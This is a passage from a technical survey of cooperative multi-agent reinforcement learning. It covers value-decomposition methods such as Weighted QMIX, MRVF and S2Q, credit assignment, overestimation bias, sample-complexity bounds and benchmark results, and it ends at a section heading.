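To act well, the agents need an accurate value for the best joint action, while the values of the others only need to stay below it. Weighted QMIX therefore multiplies each squared error by a weight, which is 1 for joint actions that might be the best and a smaller number α for the rest. In the table with the 3 and the 5, using α = 0.5 for every cell except the best one is enough to favor the fit that keeps the 8 on top. Its weighted error is then 205, compared with about 270 for the best fit that ranks action 1 last.

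A real task does not come with a list of its best joint actions, so Weighted QMIX also learns an unrestricted joint value function, which supplies the training targets. Its two variants assign the weights differently:

- Centrally-Weighted QMIX gives full weight to the joint action that the agents currently favor, and to any sample whose target exceeds the unrestricted function's value for that joint action.
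- Optimistically-Weighted QMIX gives full weight to any sample for which Q_tot is below the target.

Rashid and colleagues tested both on a task in which eight predators hunt prey. At least two predators are needed to capture one prey, and the team loses 2 points when a predator tries alone. QMIX never achieved a positive score, and QPLEX also failed, although it can represent the right values. Both variants of Weighted QMIX solved the task faster than QTRAN. Neither the weighting nor the unrestricted function was enough on its own.

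Results on StarCraft were mixed. When Rashid and colleagues reduced ε over a million steps instead of 50,000, both variants clearly outperformed the other methods on two of the easier maps. QMIX did worse with so much exploration because it had to fit many poor joint actions. On a harder map, 6h_vs_8z, only Weighted QMIX with the longer exploration learned a good policy. On another, corridor, only plain QMIX with the longer exploration won any battles. Weighted QMIX improved greatly on corridor with a different network for the unrestricted function, so the original network for that function was at least partly responsible for the poor result.

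The method also comes with a proof that some positive α always leads to the best joint action if the fit is exact, but the guarantee holds only for very small weights. The bound on α is inversely proportional to the number of joint actions, and for the crate game it is 8²/(20² × 9), or about 0.018. In the experiments, Rashid and colleagues used values from 0.1 to 0.75, and performance on StarCraft fell considerably when α was too low.

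Tao and colleagues dispute the guarantee itself. They give an example in which Centrally-Weighted QMIX moves away from the best joint action for every α, even when the agents already favor it. A two-by-two table shows how this can happen:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 4 | 0 |
| **A2** | 3 | 3 |

The best joint action is A1 with B1. A monotonic fit that ranks A1 above A2 must replace the 0 and the 3 in the right-hand column with their average, which adds 4.5α to the loss. A fit that ranks A2 above A1 only has to make the two left-hand cells equal, which adds less than α, and it matches the right-hand column exactly. The best joint action then ties for the highest Q_tot, but agent A's own utility is higher for A2, so the team earns 3. The proof does not account for such ties.

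### Exploring together

Another remedy is to change the data. In the crate game, the trouble comes from agents trying to lift at different times. If they used a shared coin flip to decide whether both lift or both play safe, neither would lift alone. An additive function could then fit the data exactly, with a utility of 4 for lifting and 0 for the safe actions, and the agents would learn to lift.

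MAVEN (Mahajan et al., 2019) extends this idea to longer tasks. The agents share a randomly drawn variable for a whole episode, and their utilities depend on it. The team can therefore follow one joint plan throughout an episode and try another in a later one, whereas separate epsilon-greedy choices rarely produce coordinated actions for several steps in a row.

Rashid and colleagues report two results from Mahajan and colleagues' theory behind MAVEN. In one matrix game, QMIX can fail if the data contain every joint action equally often. The second result is a lower bound on the probability that QMIX finds the best policy, and this bound rises with ε. The probability itself need not rise with the bound, so the result is compatible with QMIX doing worse under long exploration on StarCraft. In the three-action crate game, VDN's agents remain stuck on a safe action whatever the value of ε.

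### Getting unstuck from a poor joint action

Tao and colleagues explain these failures with what they call stable points. The agents' current choice affects the next fit because it determines which joint actions are common in the data and, in some methods, which ones get full weight. A joint action is a stable point if the fit made while it is the current choice leads the agents to choose it again. For VDN in the crate game, lifting together is a stable point for any ε below 15/16, but so is playing safe.

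A method reliably finds the best joint action only if no other joint action is stable. Tao and colleagues argue that this is nearly impossible to achieve in a single fit. ResQ, a method that adds a correction to a monotonic function, comes close because only its best joint actions are stable. But under other fits with zero error, the agents choose different joint actions, so they may abandon the best one after finding it.

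Their own method, MRVF, fits the values in several rounds. The first round works as usual and might choose the 5 in the table above. The second round fits only the improvement over that choice, and counts anything worse as zero:

max( Q(joint action) − Q(previous choice), 0 )

The 8 becomes 3 and every other cell becomes 0, so the large penalties around the best cell disappear. A monotonic function can represent this new table exactly, and the agents choose the cell that held the 8. If a further round brings no improvement, they keep the earlier choice.

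Tao and colleagues tested the method on the predator task with three different penalties for attempting a capture alone. A capture earns 10 and each predator has six actions, so if we ignore later rewards, the threshold formula applies to two predators that have reached the same prey.

| Penalty | How often each must try to capture | Most that exploration from another action provides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
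| 0 | Any positive frequency | 1/6 | All methods did well |
| 2 | More than 1/7 | 1/6 | Weighted QMIX did adequately; MRVF did best |
| 5 | More than 1/4 | 1/6 | MRVF still did well; the others scored poorly |

With a penalty of 2, exploration passes the threshold only while ε is above 6/7. In these experiments ε fell from 1 to 0.05 over 50,000 steps, so it stayed above 6/7 for about 7,500 steps. That period probably ended before the predators had learned to reach the prey together. As the penalty grew, most of the existing methods learned to avoid capturing prey at all and scored about 0.

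In random payoff games with three agents and five actions each, MRVF always found the best joint action. QMIX's payoff was close to the smallest positive one, and the payoffs of QTRAN and Weighted QMIX were between those of QMIX and MRVF. With five agents and eight actions each, positive payoffs were so rare that MRVF also often failed to find one, though it still did better than the other methods.

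However, MRVF does not meet the usual definition of CTDE, because in each new round every agent needs to know what its teammates chose in the previous round, and the team consults a joint value function to decide when to stop. Tao and colleagues note that one can view this as several rounds of communication. The method therefore avoids poor joint actions partly by giving up decentralized execution.

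### Keeping the second-best options

The best joint action may also change during training, because estimates of later rewards change as the agents improve. Jo, Lee and Han (2026), in *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a three-action game that initially gives a reward of 8 if both agents choose A, 7 if both choose B, and 6 if both choose C. After training converged, they swapped the rewards for A and C. QMIX did not find the best joint action before or after the swap. Weighted QMIX found the original best joint action but did not switch to the new one.

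The S2Q method keeps several monotonic value functions. The first learns the best joint action as usual. The second trains on targets that lower that action's value, so it learns the second-best, and another learns the third-best in the same way. During training, the team picks one of these functions at random, favoring those whose joint actions have higher values, and all agents follow it with some epsilon-greedy exploration. In the test game, S2Q already had C with C as its third option and switched to it after the swap.

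The agents must agree on which function to follow, so they communicate during training. During execution, each agent uses only its utility from the main function and doesn't need to communicate. On six of the harder StarCraft maps, S2Q won 73% of battles on average, compared with 44% for QMIX. On 6h_vs_8z, the agents at first mostly moved to survive, while S2Q kept attacks among its alternatives. As the estimated value of attacking rose, the team attacked more and won more often.

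### Redundant engineering systems

Maintenance planning is a less artificial case. Bhustali and colleagues studied systems with four deteriorating components, each with its own agent that can inspect it, repair it or do nothing. A series system needs all four components to work, while a parallel system needs only one. The systems were small enough for a planner with all the agents' information to compute near-optimal policies, which served as the reference.

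| Components that must work | Average extra cost of decentralized methods |
|---|---|
| All four (series) | 0.3% |
| One (parallel) | 10.3% |

The gap widened steadily as redundancy increased, probably because of how failure risks combine. In a series system with rare failures, the chance of a breakdown is close to the sum of the components' failure probabilities, so the value nearly splits into one term per agent. In a parallel system, the chance is the product of these probabilities, so whether a repair is worthwhile depends on what the other agents do. In the near-optimal policy, the team maintains two of the four components and lets the more expensive ones fail.

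Suppose two agents each maintain one component of a system that needs only one working component. A repair costs 1 and a system failure costs 5, so the team pays 1 if one agent repairs, 2 if both do and 5 if neither does. A repair therefore saves 4 if the teammate does nothing but wastes 1 if the teammate also repairs. Bhustali and colleagues also analyzed a simplified maintenance game and found that value decomposition can be suboptimal when components are redundant.

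The 10.3% figure averages over actor-critic methods and independent learners as well as VDN and QMIX, and the reference planner had information that separate agents lack, so the figure does not isolate the effect of value decomposition. The best decentralized policy in the parallel system, from an actor-critic method, cost 6.3% more than the reference. The learned policies were consistently cheaper than the best rule-based maintenance schedule the researchers found.

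### Actions that must fit together

In *Action-Graph Policies*, Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026) argue that better value functions cannot solve some coordination problems, because the agents still choose separately. Their method, AGP, builds a network that links every available action of every agent. Before acting, the agents pass messages through this network, and each then chooses using a summary of how its actions relate to its teammates' actions.

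In the main test, six agents each receive a private number between 0 and 1, and exactly the two agents with the highest numbers must act. AGP succeeded in 95.7% of episodes and QMIX in 23.2%. If each agent knows only its own number and acts when that number exceeds 2/3, the team succeeds in 32.9% of cases. AGP's messages carry information about every agent's observation, so the test mainly shows how much communication helps when the right choice depends on private information.

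Gupta and colleagues also offer a proof that value decomposition can represent the team's value perfectly while greedy agents still choose the wrong joint action. Their text first builds an example in which greedy play succeeds, and then replaces it with this one:

| | B0 | B1 |
|---|---|---|
| **A0** | 3 | −1 |
| **A1** | −1 | 2 |

Each value is the sum of two utilities and a pairwise term that depends on both actions. Both utilities are higher for action 1, but the pairwise term makes the team's value highest when both agents choose action 0. If each agent maximizes only its own utility, both choose action 1 and the team gets 2 instead of 3.

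The arithmetic is right, but the example does not apply to VDN or QMIX, which have no pairwise term. It describes a coordination graph, which learns values for pairs of agents, but in this case the agents ignore those values when they act. The game also does not require communication, since each agent can simply play action 0. VDN would even learn to play action 0 from uniform data, because action 0 averages 1 and action 1 averages 0.5.

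Gupta and colleagues calculate that if exactly two of five drones must climb, independent drones can succeed at most 34.6% of the time, but this limit holds only if all five climb with the same probability. If the drones have identities, two can always climb while the other three stay down, which succeeds every time.

### Are benchmark tasks close enough to monotonic?

Defenders of QMIX can reply that such games are rare, and that on most benchmark tasks the monotonic restriction helps by leaving less to learn. Tao and colleagues explain why this may hold on StarCraft. One agent's action at a single step usually changes the outcome only slightly, so there is no sharp drop next to the best joint action. On the map 3s_vs_5z, for instance, 750 of the 1,000 available points come from damage to enemies, which accumulates gradually.

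The other reason is that the best individual action is often also the best on average across a teammate's possible actions. Suppose two agents can each attack one of three enemies, one slightly weaker than the others, or do nothing. In Tao and colleagues' illustration, attacking the weak enemy together is worth 2.2, attacking another one together is worth 2, and attacking different enemies is worth about 1. No monotonic function can represent all these values, because each agent's best target depends on its teammate's. But with a teammate that picks at random, attacking the weak enemy averages 0.875 and attacking another averages 0.775. Even if both agents settle on the same stronger enemy, they lose only 0.2.

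The StarCraft results partly support the reply. Tao and colleagues counted the maps on which each method had the best or worst final win rate, including near-ties. NA²Q is another monotonic method.

| Method | Maps where it was best | Maps where it was worst |
|---|---|---|
| MRVF | 6 | 0 |
| NA²Q | 4 | 0 |
| QMIX | 3 | 1 |
| ResQ | 3 | 1 |
| Weighted QMIX | 1 | 2 |
| QPLEX | 1 | 3 |
| QTRAN | 1 | 5 |

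Most methods that relax the monotonic restriction did worse than the two that keep it. MRVF did best, but limiting it to a single round made it only slightly worse on StarCraft.

S2Q's 29-point lead over QMIX might seem to contradict this. Jo and colleagues removed one component at a time to find where the lead came from:

| Version | Average win rate on the six maps |
|---|---|
| Full S2Q | 73% |
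| Without the unrestricted value function | 71% |
| Always following the main value function in training | 55% |
| Agents choose which function to follow separately | 46% |
| QMIX | 44% |

S2Q still wins 71% of battles without the unrestricted function, when it has only monotonic value functions. Most of the improvement disappears when the agents stop trying their alternatives together. QMIX's main handicap on these maps therefore seems to be the joint actions it explores, since monotonic functions can support much better policies.

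The reply does not hold for tasks with large penalties for failed cooperation. In the predator task, QMIX went from doing well to scoring about 0 when the penalty changed but the map, the agents and the reward for a capture stayed the same.

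## Why can joint training need many samples even when the value splits?

Value decomposition reduces the number of values a team has to learn, but it does not affect how soon the agents find a reward, how easy it is to tell which agents earned it, or how accurate the training targets are. Joint training can therefore need many samples even when VDN or QMIX can represent the task's value function exactly.

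### Rare coincidences

Suppose a door opens only while every agent stands on its own button, and each agent, while exploring, is on its button in one step out of 10. If the agents move independently, two agents are both on their buttons in one step out of 100 on average, and five agents are all on theirs in one step out of 100,000. Longer but rarer visits to the buttons would bunch these coincidences together without changing the averages.

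QMIX can represent this reward exactly because stepping on a button never makes the team worse off. But it cannot learn that the buttons matter until the agents have opened the door by chance at least once. A replay buffer lets the algorithm reuse a success many times but cannot produce the first one. If heavy objects held down the other buttons during training, an agent would open the door on one step in ten, regardless of team size.

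Agents become less likely to try a particular joint change as exploration declines. With ε = 0.05 and five actions, an agent takes any particular action other than its greedy one with probability 0.01. Two agents therefore make a particular joint change once in 10,000 steps on average, and three agents once in a million.

### Credit from a shared total

Suppose reward is frequent and the team reward is exactly a sum of N terms, one per agent, as VDN assumes. Each term contains independent random noise with variance σ². To find out which of two actions is better, an agent can try each in half of m samples and compare the averages. If the agent sees its own term, the difference between the averages has variance 4σ²/m. If it sees only the total, the variance is at least 4Nσ²/m, so it needs about N times as many samples for the same precision. Its teammates' exploration adds variance because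 their changing actions also change the total.

VDN fits all the agents' terms together using their known actions, which removes the variance due to teammates' actions but not the noise in the rewards. In an experiment from Bagnell and Ng's *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, each of 400 agents has two actions. The correct one earns 1 with probability 0.8 and the wrong one with probability 0.2, so choosing correctly adds 0.6 to the average reward, and each agent's reward has a noise variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. For these rewards, the table shows roughly how many samples it takes to estimate one agent's effect with a standard error of 0.3 if all agents act at random.

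| What the estimate uses | Variance per sample | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own reward | 0.16 | 7 |
| The team total, with all agents' terms fitted together | 64 | 3,250 |
| The team total, with only this agent's action | 100 | 4,440 |

Fitting the terms together saves about a quarter of the samples but still needs hundreds of times as many as fitting to the agent's own reward. (The middle row includes about 400 samples for estimating the other coefficients.) If the rewards had no noise, the joint fit would need only 401 suitably varied samples to determine every term exactly. When Bagnell and Ng ran this comparison with a least-squares fit, the learner that saw only the total reward needed many more trials than the one that saw local rewards.

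They also proved that no algorithm can escape this problem if it learns from the total alone. In their proof, each of n agents has one right action, which earns 1, and one wrong action, which earns 0, with no noise. The total can take only n + 1 values, so m trials can have at most (n + 1)^m different outcomes and lead to at most that many final policies. But there are 2ⁿ ways to assign the right actions, and if m is too small, no such set of policies contains a good one for nearly every assignment. To come within 0.05 of the best average reward, an algorithm needs at least

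m ≥ (0.32n − 1.39) / ln(n + 1)

trials in the worst case. For a city with 100,000 traffic lights and one trial a day, Bagnell and Ng suggest that learning could take on the order of 100,000 days. The bound itself guarantees only about 2,800 days, which is still more than seven years. With local rewards, a single trial would be enough in this example, because each agent could try one action and see whether it paid. More generally, they show that the number of trials can grow with only the logarithm of n if local rewards are available, each agent has few neighbors, and exploration covers every local situation.

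Actor-critic methods face the same difficulty. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, split the variance of one agent's gradient estimate into two parts:

variance ≈ σ²(own exploration) + (N − 1) · σ²(each teammate)

The data per update must therefore grow with N to keep the error constant. Yang and Liu add that value decomposition and counterfactual baselines such as COMA's still leave noise that grows with N, which agrees with the middle row of the table. If the reward has separate terms, an algorithm can drop those that an agent cannot affect. *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that this can reduce the variance relative to a standard centralized policy gradient.

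How much this matters depends on team size. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) compares two training signals for teams of language models, a shared reward and an estimate of how the result changes when one agent is removed. For one of the roles, the noise in this estimate was 0.41 times that of the shared reward with three agents, 0.15 times with six and 0.09 times with nine. A less noisy signal did not improve training with three agents, but with nine it beat the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons.

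### Teammates who keep changing

An independent learner treats its teammates as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that this is exactly right while the teammates' policies are fixed but wrong while the teammates are learning. If the agents' rewards and movements are completely separate, a teammate's learning only adds noise. Otherwise, that learning can change which action is best.

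The two-step game from earlier, for example, offers either a certain 7 or a game that pays 8 if both agents play B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. If each agent plays B with probability p, the second option is worth 6p² + 2p, which exceeds 7 only when p is above about 0.93. A method that evaluates the agents' current policies should therefore prefer the 7 for most of training and the second option only near the end. QMIX partly avoids this problem because its target uses the best next joint action instead of the one the agents would currently take. But its targets also change as its estimates improve, and its replay buffer mostly holds joint actions from older policies.

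An agent also needs time to adjust to a change. Closing 90% of the gap to a new value takes 22 updates with a learning rate of 0.1 and about 230 with a rate of 0.01. The learning rate should be low when the team reward is noisy, so poor credit assignment also makes agents slower to adapt to one another.

In *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019), all agents instead keep their baseline policies fixed for many consecutive steps, so that each can learn in a stable environment before any of them switches. Every change of policy therefore requires a whole phase of new data.

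### Reward that hardly ever arrives

If every reward so far has been zero, a joint value of zero for every action fits the data perfectly. VDN and QMIX then have no error to divide among the agents, and these equal values don't favor any action.

Suppose two robots must each make four correct moves in a row, choosing from five moves each time, and the team earns a reward only if both succeed in the same attempt. A robot that moves at random succeeds on average once in 625 attempts, and both succeed together once in 390,625. If the team instead earned a point for each robot's success, both robots would have earned at least one point after about 940 attempts on average.

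That saving comes from dividing the reward, so robots that train together can benefit from it too, since VDN can represent the sum of the two points exactly. Comparing separate training with frequent rewards to joint training with a single final reward therefore mixes the effect of the rewards with the effect of training separately.

Sparse reward is also different from sparse interaction. The two robots might never come near each other and still receive no reward until both have finished.

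### Targets that are too high

Q-learning computes its targets from the highest estimated action value at the next step, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose an agent has two actions that are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher estimate is +1 three times out of four, so it averages 0.5. VDN adds up one such maximum per agent, so with ten agents it would overestimate the team's value by 5 on average.

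Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QSIM*, derive an upper bound on this bias. If the estimate for every joint action has an independent normal error with standard deviation σ, the bias is at most

σ √(2N ln |A|)

where |A| is the number of actions per agent. With five actions, that is 2.5σ for two agents and 5.7σ for ten. The assumption of independent errors does not fit VDN or QMIX, since their joint values share the same utilities. But the example above leads to the same growth. For N agents the bias is 0.5N and the error of any one joint value has a standard deviation of √N, so the bias is 0.5√N standard deviations.

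The bias also compounds, because each target contains an estimate trained on earlier targets. With γ = 0.99, a constant bias at every step can accumulate to about 100 times its size. In practice the errors differ between actions, so the agents pursue actions whose estimates are too high by chance and need more samples to find out that these are no better. If all actions were overestimated equally, the agents would still choose correctly.

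Li and colleagues compared QMIX's estimates with the returns that the agents actually earned on several StarCraft maps, and found a substantial positive error that built up during training. Their method, QSIM, replaces the highest next value with a weighted average. The average covers joint actions in which at most one agent departs from its top choice, and gives more weight to actions that are likely to have similar effects. This reduced the error, and win rates rose with the same number of samples:

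| Map | Environment steps | QMIX | QMIX with QSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 1.5 million | 97.9% | 99.4% |
| 8m_vs_9m | 2 million | 69.4% | 96.6% |
| MMM2 | 2 million | 38.3% | 75.6% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 5 million | 15.0% | 57.1% |

But lower targets alone are not enough. RES, an earlier method that also counteracts overestimation, reached 72.4% on MMM2 but only 16.5% on 10m_vs_11m, where plain QMIX reached 76.0%.

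### The curse of multiagents

Theoretical work on sample complexity concerns how the number of samples must grow with team size. The first step is to count what must be learned. For ten agents with five actions each, an additive payoff table has only 41 free parameters, so without noise, 41 well-chosen samples would determine all 9,765,625 entries, including those for joint actions the team has never tried.

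Most tasks also have many states. *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Anand, Karmarkar and Qu, 2024) notes that a full Q-table for n agents has (|S||A|)ⁿ entries, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions per agent. For robots with five actions each on a grid of 25 cells, the table has 15,625 entries for two robots and about 9 × 10²⁰ for ten.

*V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) calls the exponential growth of the joint action space the "curse of multiagents". This growth affects algorithms that learn a separate value for every joint action, as a fully centralized learner does. *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2023) explains that this is why algorithms that directly estimate the environment's model or the agents' Q-values typically need exponentially many samples.

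V-learning avoids the curse without assuming, as VDN and QMIX do, that the joint value has a simpler form. Each agent runs the following procedure on its own:

1. It stores one value for each state and time step, with no entries for actions.
2. In each state, it chooses among its own actions with an adversarial bandit algorithm. Such an algorithm guarantees that the agent's average reward will be close to that of the best single action in hindsight, whatever the other agents do.
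3. It updates the state's value from the reward and the value of the next state.

The guarantee in step 2 holds whatever the other agents do, even while they are learning. Jin and colleagues prove that about H⁵SA/ε² episodes are enough, where H is the length of an episode, S the number of states, A the largest number of actions any agent has, and ε the permitted error. An earlier centralized algorithm needs about H⁴S²/ε² episodes multiplied by the product of all the agents' action counts. For ten agents with five actions each, that product is 9,765,625, while A is 5.

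The bound describes how the required number of episodes grows, but it is far too loose to predict how many a real team would need. For two robots on the 25-cell grid, with episodes of 25 steps and a permitted error of 1, it gives about 30 billion episodes before constants and logarithms are included. It also assumes that every agent observes the full state. V-learning trains independent learners, so its success does not show that CTDE methods in general escape the curse of multiagents.

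### Equilibrium or best policy

What V-learning finds is an equilibrium, which may be much worse than the team's best policy. There are three common kinds:

- In a Nash equilibrium, each agent acts independently, and none can do better by changing only its own policy.
- In a correlated equilibrium, the agents may coordinate through a shared random signal. None can do better by changing its action after learning what the signal tells it to do.
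- In a coarse correlated equilibrium, none can do better by ignoring the signal altogether and following a policy of its own. This is the weakest condition.

The bound above is for the coarse kind. With ordinary correlated equilibria, the number of episodes grows with A² instead of A.

*Cooperative Multi-agent RL with Communication constraints* (Xiong and Singh, 2026) calls such a result an agent-wise local maximum when all agents share one reward, meaning that no single agent can raise the team's reward by more than ε. In the crate game, leaving the crate on the ground is an agent-wise local maximum because an agent that lifts alone reduces the reward. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* gives a two-agent example in which the gap between an equilibrium and the best policy can be arbitrarily large.

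Most guarantees stop here because no algorithm can be guaranteed to find the best policy for every possible payoff table without exponentially many samples. Suppose exactly one of the 9,765,625 joint actions has a payoff of 1 and the rest have a payoff of 0. The other payoffs give no information about where the 1 is, so even a search that never repeats a joint action needs about 4.9 million trials on average. Yet almost every joint action is a Nash equilibrium, because at least two agents would have to change their actions to reach the 1 and neither gains by changing alone. An algorithm can therefore find an equilibrium immediately and still receive a payoff of 0.

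Finding an approximate Nash equilibrium is easier when agents share a reward than when their interests conflict. Any change that helps one agent then helps them all, so the agents can improve one after another until none can improve further. Song, Mei and Bai (2021), in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*, point out that the problem can take exponentially many samples in general, even in games with two actions per player and no noise. For a class of games that includes those with a shared reward, they give an algorithm whose sample requirement grows with the sum of the agents' action counts, which is 50 for ten agents with five actions each.

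Guarantees relative to the team's best policy need further assumptions about the task. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the agents move independently and that the reward has diminishing returns, so an extra agent adds less to a larger team. This suits drones that watch for cars, since two drones over the same street see the same cars. The algorithm chooses a policy for the first drone, then the best addition for the second, and so on. The resulting joint policy always achieves at least half of the optimal value.

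A small example shows how the team's result can fall to nearly half of the best possible. The first drone can watch either a street with ten cars or one with nine, while the second can reach only the street with ten. If the first drone chooses the street with ten, the second adds nothing, and the team sees ten cars instead of 19. When the drones' dynamics are unknown, Chen and colleagues' learning algorithm approaches the same guarantee of one half, with complexity polynomial in the number of agents.

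Zolfimoselo, Geroliminis and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards*, extend this approach to rewards that also diminish over time, for example when a drone returns to a road it has just checked. They guarantee a fraction (1 − c)/(2 − c) of the optimum, where c measures how much visits made before a fixed time window still reduce the value of a new visit. The fraction is one half when c = 0 and 0.46 when c = 0.135. They assume that the dynamics are known, so their result bounds computation, not the number of samples.

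Assuming diminishing returns excludes the crate game, because the second agent there adds more than the first. Anand and colleagues rely on similarity between agents instead. Their algorithm learns with only k of the n agents, and its gap to the optimal policy shrinks roughly as 1/√k, regardless of n. Halving the gap therefore takes about four times as many sampled agents. However, the agents must be interchangeable or belong to known types, and the reward can link each of them only to a single central agent, not to the others. During execution, each agent must also observe the states of k − 1 others.

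| Result | Main assumptions | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Every agent observes the full state | A coarse correlated equilibrium |
| Song and colleagues | The same, and a shared reward or similar structure | A Nash equilibrium |
| Chen and colleagues | Independent movement, diminishing returns | Half of the team's optimum |
| Anand and colleagues | Similar agents linked through a central one | Close to the team's optimum |

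### Interactions among a few agents at a time

Between an additive table and an unstructured one lie tables made up of terms that each involve only a few agents. For ten agents with five actions each, the number of free parameters depends on the largest group in any one term:

| Largest group in one term | Free parameters |
|---|---|
| 1 agent (additive) | 41 |
| 2 agents | 761 |
| 3 agents | 8,441 |
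| 10 agents (unstructured) | 9,765,625 |

Representing a penalty for collisions between two robots takes only the second row, so a team can relax VDN's assumption without needing millions of parameters.

In *Exploiting Structure in Offline Multi-Agent RL*, Zhan, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) call the corresponding property interaction rank. An agent's reward has interaction rank K if it is a sum of terms that each depend on that agent and at most K − 1 others. The paper studies offline learning, in which the agents learn from a fixed dataset and cannot explore.

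Learning is difficult in that setting because the learned policy may favor joint actions that are rare in the data. Suppose the data come from ten agents that each chose uniformly at random among five actions, and the new policy always takes one particular joint action. Each agent then takes its part of that joint action five times as often as in the data, but the team takes the full joint action 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 times as often. A reward model could have a small average error on the data and still be very wrong about that joint action, because an error on such a rare action barely changes the average.

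If the reward has a low interaction rank, the model has to be right only about small groups of agents, and the data contain each small group's actions far more often. Zhan and colleagues prove that, when each agent's actions become at most C times as common, the squared error grows by a factor of at most about

(2(N − 1))^(2(K−1)) · C^K

instead of C^N. With N = 10, K = 2 and C = 5, this is 8,100 instead of 9,765,625. For small shifts the bound does not help. With C = 2 it is 1,296, while the general bound is 1,024.

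The guarantee for tasks with several steps also requires that no agent affects another's movements, and it is again for a coarse correlated equilibrium. Because the data already exist, the result does not address how long it takes for rare coincidences to occur.

### When dividing the task lowers the bound

Su and Wu (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, compare a single learner with a team on the same task. The team's agents are language models that take turns writing an answer in K segments. Each agent writes one segment after reading the prompt and the earlier segments, and the reward arrives when the answer is complete. The bounds give the number of samples that is enough to come within ε of the best available policy with high probability. The single learner has d effective trainable parameters, and agent i has dᵢ. The last column assumes four agents, each with a quarter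 of the single learner's parameters. All entries omit constants and logarithms.

| Task | Samples that are enough | Relative to one learner |
|---|---|---|
| One learner | d/ε² | 1 |
| Team, independent parts | (largest dᵢ)/ε² | 1/4 |
| Team, dependent parts | K² · (sum of dᵢ)/ε² | 16 |

Segments are independent when the reward for each one depends only on the prompt and that segment. Every complete answer then gives every agent a useful sample, so the hardest segment determines how many answers the team needs. When the reward for a segment also depends on earlier segments, mistakes can carry over from one agent to the next. Su and Wu therefore require each agent to be K times as accurate, which multiplies the number of samples by K².

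Treating the agents' parameters as a single policy and training them together avoids the factor of K². Su and Wu's bound for one learner then applies, with d equal to the sum of the dᵢ. All these bounds are upper limits on the number of samples needed, so comparing them shows where a team might save samples but does not prove that a single learner must use more.

The experiments agree with the bounds. Su and Wu used a synthetic prediction task and GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with a language model of 1.5 billion parameters. When they joined several questions to create independent parts, the team learned from fewer samples than the single learner. The single learner did better when they created dependent parts by splitting each solution into a thinking stage and a solving stage.

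A third result covers tasks that do not divide cleanly. If the team trains as if its parts were independent, and this misstates the reward of some answers by up to α, then (largest dᵢ)/(ε − 2α)² samples are enough. With four equal agents and ε = 0.1, the sufficient number is 0.69 times that for a single learner if α is 0.02, and 1.56 times if α is 0.03. Once α reaches 0.05, the result gives no guarantee, however many samples the team collects.

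Only part of this carries over to robots that train in a shared environment, so the 1/K saving can't be assumed to hold for them. Su and Wu's single learner corresponds to a fully centralized learner, and they do not test a CTDE method such as QMIX. Their agents act one after another and can read everything written so far, while robots act at the same time and see only part of the situation. The analysis also assumes independent samples from a fixed distribution, so it leaves out exploration and teammates whose behavior changes during training.

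The 2α, by contrast, does not depend on language models. If a simplified reward misstates the value of every policy by at most α, it can understate the best policy's value by α and overstate another's by α, so the team may choose a policy that is up to 2α worse than the best. The limit is tighter for the two robots with parcels if each learns the best policy for its own deliveries, using a reward that ignores collisions, and collisions do not affect how the robots move. This reward never understates a policy's value, so the team loses at most the average penalty for the collisions that the learned policies cause.

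## How many samples do QMIX and its rivals use on benchmarks?

The theoretical bounds are too loose to predict how many steps a real team needs, so the practical evidence comes from benchmarks. Most benchmark studies train each method for a fixed number of steps and report its score. The scores show which method is ahead at that point, but not how many more steps the others would need to catch up.

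### Decomposed, independent and fully centralized learners

Sunehag and colleagues compared all three kinds of learner when they introduced VDN. They used seven tasks in which two agents move through small mazes and see only a few cells ahead. In Switch, the agents must get past each other, and one map has only a single corridor. In Fetch, they carry items back to a drop point. In Checkers, an apple earns the team 10 points if the first agent takes it but only 1 if the second does. They ran each of the nine network designs ten times per task, for 50,000 episodes per run. If every episode ran its full 5,000 steps, one run took 250 million steps.

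The designs with value decomposition did much better than both independent learners and a fully centralized learner, which had to choose among 8 × 8 = 64 joint actions. Sunehag and colleagues measured both final performance and the area under the learning curve, which is larger for methods that learn quickly.

In one design that helps explain the result, the network received both agents' observations, as in the fully centralized learner, but still added up two sets of utilities. This design beat the fully centralized learner, so the sum helped even with the same information. It did worse than the designs in which the agents were more separate.

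On the Fetch map with one corridor, VDN agents with separate weights suffered from the lazy agent problem, while agents that shared weights and knew their roles learned the task perfectly. In Checkers, sharing weights caused problems because one agent's rewards were ten times as large as the other's.

These experiments date from 2017 and cover only two agents. *Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) compares nine methods, including a fully centralized learner. The agents choose tasks on a grid, travel to them and carry them out. The smallest configurations have three agents and six tasks, which gives 6³ = 216 joint choices at the start. With five agents and 100 tasks, there are ten billion. Training lasted 2 million steps on the smaller configurations and 20 million on the larger ones, with five seeds (runs with different random numbers).

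The methods often scored about the same, with average returns within 1% of each other in 121 of 276 pairings. But methods with similar returns can differ in how well their agents coordinate. In one test with five agents and 12 tasks, Cardei and colleagues penalized agents that chose a task and lost it to a teammate. Even with this penalty, independent Q-learning (IQL) had a conflict rate of 0.233, compared with 0.124 for QMIX. The penalty changed each method's task return by less than 0.4%.

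### SMAC and the EPyMARL benchmark

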